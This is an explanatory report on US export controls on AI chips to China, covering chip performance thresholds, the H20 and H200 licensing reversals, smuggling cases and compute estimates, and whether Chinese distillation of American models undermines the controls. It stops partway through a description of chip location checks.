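# Export controls on AI chips and models, and whether copying a model by querying it undermines them

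## What do the controls protect, and how could querying a model get round them?

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022, and has widened the restrictions over time, with some reversals. The reasoning is that a developer without enough chips cannot build or run the most capable AI models. Such a developer can still send questions to a leading American model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the practice undermines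 the chip controls. Whether it does depends on how one interprets the purpose of the controls, and on how much of a model's ability a competitor can recover from its answers.

### Chips, training and answers

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The most common kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), began as hardware for drawing images on a screen. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres to work on a single job. People in the field call the chips' computing power "compute" and measure it in either chips or arithmetic operations.

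A language model is a file of numbers called weights, and a training run sets their values. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the chips process a vast body of text. At each step the model predicts the next word or word fragment, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In post-training, which follows, the developer uses selected examples, human ratings and exercises with checkable answers to teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and carry out tasks.

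Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model, alter it or pass it on. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends a query, the company's chips compute an answer, and the company sends back only that answer.

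Training is the best-known use of compute, and the publicly quoted figure is often the cost of one run. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, became famous for training its V3 model for $5.576 million, or about 2.8 million chip-hours at two dollars an hour. In written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen pointed out that this covered only the final, successful pre-training run. It left out the hundreds of earlier experiments, the post-training, and the cost of running the finished model.

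Developers also use compute to make training data. An existing model writes millions of solutions or worked examples, and the next model learns from them. Serving users, which engineers call inference, also takes compute, and the amount grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute, even though one training run needs vastly more than one answer.

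A Chinese developer that distills an American model by querying it uses the American company's chips to generate training data. It must still find its own chips to train its model and serve its users.

### Why governments chose chips

AI development requires data, algorithms and compute, and a government could in principle restrict a rival's access to any of them. Data and algorithms are hard to contain. Toner notes that an algorithmic secret may be only a sentence or two long, and that researchers take such secrets with them when they change employers. Even the weights of a leading model fit in a file of several terabytes, which a thief with access to the right machine could copy.

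Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips, as physical objects, are a good point of control. A data centre with thousands of chips is hard to hide because it is large and uses a great deal of power. A seller can withhold a chip, which nobody can do with a published idea. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few firms can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, owns the overwhelming majority of the most advanced production lines, and a handful of suppliers dominate the machines and design work that those lines need. Someone who stole the design of a leading chip would still have to find a factory able to produce it.

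Sastry and colleagues also list weaknesses, including that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. Distillation has a similar effect because it also lets developers get more capability out of each chip.

### What an export control is

An export control is a requirement to get a licence before sending something abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these requirements for goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

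A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application together with other agencies. The chance of approval depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, so the licence requirement works much like a ban. Under "case-by-case" review, the outcome is open. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved one group of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The group covers Nvidia's H200 and any chip below certain limits on speed and memory bandwidth. The seller must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer as a result and that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before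 export. The chips are still controlled, but a seller that meets these conditions may now get a licence.

The requirements also cover resale in another country and certain uses. Since November 2026, they have also covered chips for data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

### Four aims that run together

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS said it had imposed the 2022 controls to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. It reasoned that advanced chips help in developing weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on those chips can improve the design and use of all of these. By January 2026 BIS was describing US objectives more broadly, as maintaining American "technological superiority", and it attached conditions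 to H200 sales partly to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. These statements include at least four goals, and distillation affects each differently.

The oldest goal of the controls is to deny military use. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), until 2022 the United States mainly refused exports that were likely to serve military purposes or that would take away its advantage in technologies with military applications. A distilled model could undermine this goal even if it were well behind the best models, because last year's capability may still be very useful to an army. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, though the contracts don't show how much those models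 owe to distillation. Other military work, such as simulating a weapon on a supercomputer, requires computation that depends on the hardware itself and that a chatbot's answers can't replace.

A second goal is to slow Chinese development of frontier models, the most capable of the day. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the controls were never really about semiconductors. By its account, GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 GPUs to train, and a single frontier model might take millions by 2030. On this view, the controls can work without being a perfect embargo, because China's total chip supply matters less than whether one Chinese developer can gather enough chips in one place to train a leading model. Distillation helps such a developer approach what the teacher model can already do, but going further requires its own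 experiments and training, which take chips.

Some critics think the controls fail at this goal for a reason unrelated to copying. They say scarcity forces Chinese companies to become efficient, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggested that the controls may be speeding China up. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) answered that leading American companies constantly look for the same efficiencies. This dispute is separate from the one about distillation, although both sides in each often cite DeepSeek.

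Another aim is to limit how widely China can deploy AI. A company might have an excellent model but lack the chips to offer it to a hundred million people, or to run thousands of copies of it as automated workers. For this reason, an article in The Wire China called for restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to running finished models. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a long-term effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies need both to develop and to deploy frontier models. Copying a model's answers doesn't give a company more chips, but it may help it do more with the chips it has, because developers also use distillation to transfer the abilities of a large model to a small one that is cheaper to run. Google makes its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models this way.

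Finally, the controls are meant to protect the United States' lead over other countries. Three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser gave a speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), that abandoned the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. That lead can shrink even if American progress doesn't slow. Distillation threatens this goal most directly, because every improvement in an American model also improves what a follower can copy. But the United States also leads in compute. Just Security quotes a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent. Distillation could bring the two countries' models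 closer together without changing those shares.

The US government has not ranked these goals, and its policy has shifted between them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the record inconsistent, citing the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, which President Trump scrapped in May 2025 before relaxing controls on some advanced chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the H200 decision in a BIS press release, arguing that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". That commercial aim conflicts with at least two of the other goals, slower development and limited deployment.

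### The bypass argument

The claim that distillation defeats the controls has support inside the US government as well as among AI companies. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning that distilling American models is central to China's AI strategy, as Kobie reported in *What is AI distillation?* (2026). Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

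1. Building a highly capable model costs a great deal of compute.
2. The model's capability shows in its answers.
3. A developer that cannot buy the chips can buy the answers.
4. By training a student model on those answers, the developer gains much of the capability for much less compute than the original cost.
5. Therefore limits on chips fail to limit capability.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 1 outright, but the level of performance it applies to keeps rising, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given level. The Wire China estimates that this requirement halves roughly every eight months, which over twelve years makes eighteen halvings, a factor of about 262,000. At that rate, a result that strained the richest company's budget would need less than a twentieth of the compute three years later, even if nobody copied a model. The premise is safer for frontier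 models, because their developers have tended to put the savings into still larger training runs.

Premise 2 is partly true. An answer shows the model's conclusion and perhaps some of its working, but not the weights, the training data or the developer's methods. This is why Toner insists that no one can steal a whole model through distillation. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed answer. If so, DeepSeek evidently wanted something that the finished answers did not contain.

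Premise 3 has the strongest evidence so far. In a commentary on whether trade-secret law covers distillation, the Institute for Law & AI observes that anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, yet it attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. People dispute whether providers could make the premise false, and how much that would burden their honest customers.

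The main dispute is over premise 4. Anthropic says that distillation lets a competitor acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. It is well placed to see the query traffic, but it cannot inspect the resulting models, and it is both the injured party and a long-standing supporter of the chip controls. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours government action but cautions that a teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned, and that distillation may contribute little to reinforcement learning, the form of post-training in which a model improves by trial and error. Toner thinks that distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some phases of the work, but that public information does not show how much this matters. She thinks it unlikely to be the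 main reason Chinese companies keep up.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a developer that needs less compute still needs some. If, hypothetically, distillation halved the compute needed to reach a level the teacher had already reached, a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips could do what used to take a fifth of them. It would still be better off with more chips. Anthropic draws the opposite policy conclusion from the one step 5 invites. It argues that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits distillation. The strength of that reply depends on how much compute distillation saves, and on whether the goal is to keep Chinese developers below a certain level or only behind.

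## How do the rules decide which AI chips China may buy?

The American rules separate advanced chips from ordinary ones mostly by numerical limits. Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods sets limits on a chip's speed and on its speed per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has repeatedly built products for Chinese customers that fell just within the limits then in force, and the government has then tightened its rules. Since January 2026, the government has also loosened its restrictions by licensing some chips that 3A090 still classes as advanced.

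### Measuring a chip

The measure of speed is total processing performance, or TPP. The text of 3A090, as given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. AI chips typically do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length puts the two on the same scale. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

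Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, shows how the calculation works. NVIDIA (2023) lists it at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the developer has set half the weights to zero. The rule counts speed without sparsity, which is half the listed figure, or about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit figures give the same TPP. The 64-bit figure, 67 trillion, gives only about 4,300, but the rule uses the highest result.

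A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. A designer could split the H100 design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and sell them as a set. To prevent this, 3A090 also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. Each smaller chip would have a quarter of the H100's TPP and a quarter of its area, so its performance density would be the same.

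The strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers a chip with either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers a chip with either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards, fall outside both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800.

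Here is how four Nvidia chips compare. The A100 is the H100's predecessor, and its memory figure is for the 80-gigabyte version. The H20 is a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China, and the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
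| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

The A100 is only 4 percent over the 4,800 limit, while the H100 and H200 are at more than three times that limit. The H20 falls below the lower tier on both measures, with a TPP 32 points short of 2,400 and a density under 3.2. Nvidia made the H20 by switching off much of the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon used in the H100.

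Complying with the density limits wastes silicon. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 stays out of the lower tier only if its density is below 1.6, which would take about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, nearly four times the area of an H100. However, no density limit applies below a TPP of 1,600. A buyer could in principle link ten such chips to match one H100, but this would require more wiring and power and add delay.

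### The limit on chip-to-chip speed

These thresholds date from October 2023. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first controls a year earlier, it cited China's strategy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces. Under the original version of 3A090, a chip needed a licence only if it both reached a speed of 4,800, on essentially the same scale as today, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

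The second condition made sense for training because the chips in a training run have to exchange partial results at every step, and slow links leave fast processors idle. BIS had in effect set the threshold at the level of the A100, whose links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia complied with the 2022 rule by slowing the links between its chips and leaving the processors unchanged. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the full arithmetic speed of an H100 and links at less than half the H100's 900 gigabytes a second. Both were good chips for training. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and its engineers put much of their effort into scheduling the work so that the slower links delayed it less. This suggests that the rule required some extra engineering time from Chinese developers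 but did little to limit the raw compute they could buy.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the chip-to-chip condition, so that speed alone could trigger the licence requirement, and added performance density as a criterion. The A800 and H800 immediately became controlled. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries and applied the presumption of denial to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they operate. Without the rule on headquarters and parents, a Chinese company could have ordered the same chips for a subsidiary abroad.

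One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but said it was simplifying the calculation anyway. It also defended acting without a long notice period, saying that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on chipmaking tools and components.

### What a speed limit misses

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 thresholds. It has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processing units. The thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth, though it matters more than arithmetic speed for some work.

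This is because a language model produces one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the chip has to read through the model's weights for each one. A model with 70 billion weights stored in one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user. The limit is 48 for an H100 and about 69 for an H200. The chip's arithmetic speed hardly matters here. Each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, which an H20 working at 8 bits finishes in half a millisecond, but reading the weights takes over 17 milliseconds, so the processing units are idle about 97 percent of the time.

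Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once and use them for everyone's next token. On the same figures, an H20 can serve about 37 users at once before its processors become the bottleneck, and an H100 nearly 300. Long prompts also favour the H100, because the chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together. So the H20 is no substitute for an H100 in a busy service with short exchanges. But the chip must also read a separate store of data for each user's conversation, which grows with the length of the text and can reach several gigabytes. Memory therefore becomes more of a constraint again for models that reason at length before answering and for agents that work for hours.

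The same applies to reinforcement learning, because the model has to write many attempts at each problem, and this ordinary text generation can take up a large share of the compute. When BIS first set its thresholds in 2022, training mostly meant pre-training, which depends most on raw speed and fast links between chips. By the time reasoning models appeared in late 2024, a chip that was slow by the official measure could do a good deal of the work of improving them.

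In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or the two combined. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. Three months later, in July, the administration said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The thresholds in 3A090 did not change during this time. By August, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

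### The H200 policy

The next reversal came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had restricted by special letter nine months earlier.

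The January rule changes how officials review applications but does not change 3A090 itself. Chips are eligible for case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is about a quarter below both limits, with a rated bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is much closer to them, with a TPP of roughly 20,900 and a bandwidth of roughly 6,000. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well over the TPP limit, at about 36,000 for the standard B200. The H200 qualifies only because TPP is calculated without sparsity; with sparsity, it would score nearly 32,000.

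This rule does cap total memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined that to include memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so that a designer cannot get under the cap by moving memory chips around. According to its summary, the rule applies only to products already on sale in the United States when it came out. That would stop Nvidia from designing another chip to meet the limits, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20.

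The rule caps shipments of a chip to China at half of those to American customers, counted over the product's whole life. A chip that sold well in America can therefore be shipped to China in large numbers, even if American buyers have since moved on to something better. The laboratory that checks the chips before export may test a sample from each batch. The rule still prohibits military and weapons uses, as well as giving military users remote access to the chips.

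If the Chinese buyer is a cloud company, the seller must list the remote customers that company intends to serve in China and seven other places. The seller must also verify that the cloud company and its customers will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application. BIS says it will routinely check such statements, but both BIS and American exporters have few ways to observe what a Chinese cloud company's customers do with their models. The conditions on speed and quantity are much easier to verify than those on use.

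The new policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200s in Taiwan, and direct shipments from there to China still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore go to the United States for testing, and the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff when they arrive.

### What has reached China

China received almost no Nvidia H200 chips in the first half of 2026. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of them so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Washington does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

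Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips picked up in August. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) put them at about 10,000 chips each for Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. US licenses allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

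Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. She said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter ending 25 October, and gave no reason for the halt. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which reported her remarks, also noted that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

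These figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. At a more realistic $30,000 each, it would cover 80,000 chips, about as many as eight companies would have received at 10,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the count is too high. If the count is right, the chips would add greatly to China's compute, and mainland developers now need only Beijing's permission to get them, because US export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China.

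### Do sales keep China dependent?

One objection to the chip controls is that they push Chinese companies towards Chinese suppliers. Developers write their software for a particular kind of chip, and most of the world's AI software runs on Nvidia's. If Chinese developers keep buying from Nvidia, the argument goes, they will keep depending on American technology, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will lose the revenue and users they need to improve. Nvidia can also spend its Chinese earnings on research. Kessler used this kind of reasoning to defend the H200 decision. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as adding that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

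However, selling chips to China creates dependence only if China cooperates. Beijing restricted H200 imports to rely less on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. A government prepared to leave hundreds of thousands of chips in storage is probably buying only enough to fill the gap until its own industry catches up. Dependence on hardware also gives the United States less leverage than it may seem, because Washington can withhold only future chips, and those already sold will work for years. And if Chinese chipmakers are limited mainly by what their factories can produce, losing a customer to Nvidia barely reduces their sales, because they could not have filled the order. In that case, H200 sales add to China's total compute without doing much to hold back Huawei.

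By the autumn of 2026 the United States was offering China the chips and the Chinese government was rejecting most of them. Supporters of sales can answer that Beijing came to distrust American supply because of the controls, and that China might have stayed dependent without them. That may well be true, but it is an argument against imposing the controls in 2022, and it doesn't show that selling chips now would restore that dependence.

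### Controls on making the chips

Limits on Nvidia's sales would achieve little if a Chinese company could have equivalent chips made in Taiwan or in China. Four further controls address this.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips made abroad. Without it, the controls would not normally cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and ships to China. The rule places a foreign-made item under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory that relies on equipment derived from them. Every leading chip factory uses American tools and design software, so in practice the rule covers every advanced AI chip outside China. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November 2026, even as it formally removed most of the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme.

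A second set of controls covers the machines that make chips. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for certain chipmaking tools, and for a much wider range of goods if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips in China or to build chipmaking tools there. It also restricted the help that American citizens and companies could give to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. But the United States does not make every critical machine. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to sell one to China. Chinese factories still make AI chips with older equipment, though in smaller numbers and with more defects.

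High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor and makes the high bandwidths in the table above possible. In December 2024 BIS added a third part to 3A090 to control memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area, a threshold that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The limit does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, because the processor's own thresholds govern the whole unit. It is aimed at Chinese companies that design their own processors and would otherwise buy the memory from South Korea or the United States. Without HBM, a fast processor could do arithmetic faster than its memory could supply data, which is the opposite of the H20's limitation.

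The last of these controls concerns foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry may not know what a chip is for, and a customer can misstate its performance. In 2024 analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Under a rule BIS issued in January 2025, a foundry that makes a logic chip on a "16/14 nanometre" process or anything more advanced must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. The customer's word is not enough to rebut this presumption.

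The foundry can rebut the presumption with a data sheet from a BIS-approved designer. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The count is a good proxy because the foundry can estimate it without trusting the customer, by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. An A100 has 54 billion transistors and an H100 has 80 billion, so a chip under the limit is unlikely to be a strong AI processor. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers without BIS approval, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

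### The defence bill

Nearly all of this system rests on agency rules, which an administration can change quickly. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, without prior public comment, because export control law exempts BIS from the usual procedure. Members of Congress who dislike the H200 policy have therefore tried to write parts of the system into statute. They attached three measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

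The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already denies licences for those chips by default, so the immediate effect would be to stop the President from licensing them as he did the H200. Congress would get 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad.

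The MATCH Act covers chipmaking tools and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. An earlier draft banned ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but Faisal reports that negotiators softened the bill to allow servicing with American permission. The Netherlands has a stake in these rules because ASML, a Dutch company, expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, said the revised text would still cut off several critical tools that China can buy today.

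A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). McGuire said the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. This would write into law a restriction that BIS had begun to impose by rule three weeks earlier.

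## How else does computing power reach Chinese developers?

Licensed sales supply only part of the compute that Chinese developers use. They also have chips from earlier years, buy smuggled ones, rent chips in other countries, and order from Huawei and other Chinese designers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips inside China and those that Chinese companies can use remotely. It converts them to "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, and warns that this unit leaves out memory and software. Smugglers file false customs forms, cloud contracts are private, and Huawei doesn't publish its output, so every total is an estimate, usually with a wide margin of error.

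### Chips already in China

Chinese developers can keep using chips that arrived before export controls covered them. High-Flyer, the investment fund that created DeepSeek, had a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. In August 2023, while the A800 and H800 were still legal to export to China, the Financial Times reported that China's largest internet companies had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Roughly $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due that year, which together can do as much arithmetic as 32,000 H100s. The rest was for chips due in 2024, by which time exporting them required a licence.

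The H20 added far more. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would sell China over a million of them that year. A million H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million. They therefore match about eight times as many H100s when running a model for users with long conversations as when pre-training one.

These older chips matter less as new generations come out, since one B200 does as much arithmetic as seven A100s. China can also still buy weaker Nvidia data-centre chips, the L20 and L2, that fall just under the limits. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that their sales had been fairly small.

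### Smuggling through third countries

In a typical smuggling scheme, a front company orders servers as if for its own use, often in a country that can buy them freely, and then sends them on to China under false papers. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists a series of American prosecutions, most of them still at the stage of allegations:

- In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles over at least 21 shipments, worth tens of millions of dollars, through Singapore and Malaysia.
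- In November 2025 they charged four people with using a Florida property company as a front.
- A December 2025 case involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Warehouse workers allegedly put an invented brand name on the chips and declared them as "adapters". One defendant pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over an attempt to order 750 servers, worth $170 million, through Thai front companies.
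- The largest case, also from March 2026, is against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China, and of using dummy servers to deceive auditors.

Each server in the Thai case cost about $227,000, and servers of this kind usually hold eight chips. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 11,000 servers with 88,000 chips.

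The best-known estimate of the whole smuggling trade comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. In 2025, its researchers concluded that smugglers had probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because court records and press reports reveal only individual deals, and researchers have to guess how many others stayed hidden. If the allegations against the Super Micro group are true, that one network handled more than half as many chips as the median estimate for all of 2024, which makes the low end of the range hard to believe.

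Trade records provide further evidence. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings. It traces restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, follows shipments through Southeast Asia, and maps the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and that US officials suspect of passing chips to China. Other reports give larger sums for Megaspeed because they measure different things. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the suspected diversion at $7.5 billion or more, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, only some of which may have ended in China.

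The highest and most recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's work. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so the number of chips depends on the model. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, and a Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts. So 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 Blackwells. If most of those chips were smuggled, either smuggling has grown a great deal since 2024 or the CNAS median was too low.

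Some of these chips seem to have reached DeepSeek, a leading developer. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a December 2025 report that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. A senior Trump administration official later confirmed to Reuters that DeepSeek had used Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would probably remove the technical signs of which chips it had used.

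The main new measure against smuggling, in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Smugglers have used these countries most, and the Commerce Department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says it must do monthly. Commerce can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion. Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, told Rogelberg that the smuggling networks will probably have to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. That would raise their costs, but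 these places buy so many chips legitimately that a false order is easier to hide.

### Checking where a chip is

A licence officer sees only what the buyer says it intends to do. The Chip Security Act in the defence bill would add checks after the sale. A June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have Commerce consult chip companies, security and privacy specialists, and researchers before deciding which "chip security mechanisms" to require.

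One proposed mechanism measures how quickly a chip replies to a message. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and the time that the exchange took.

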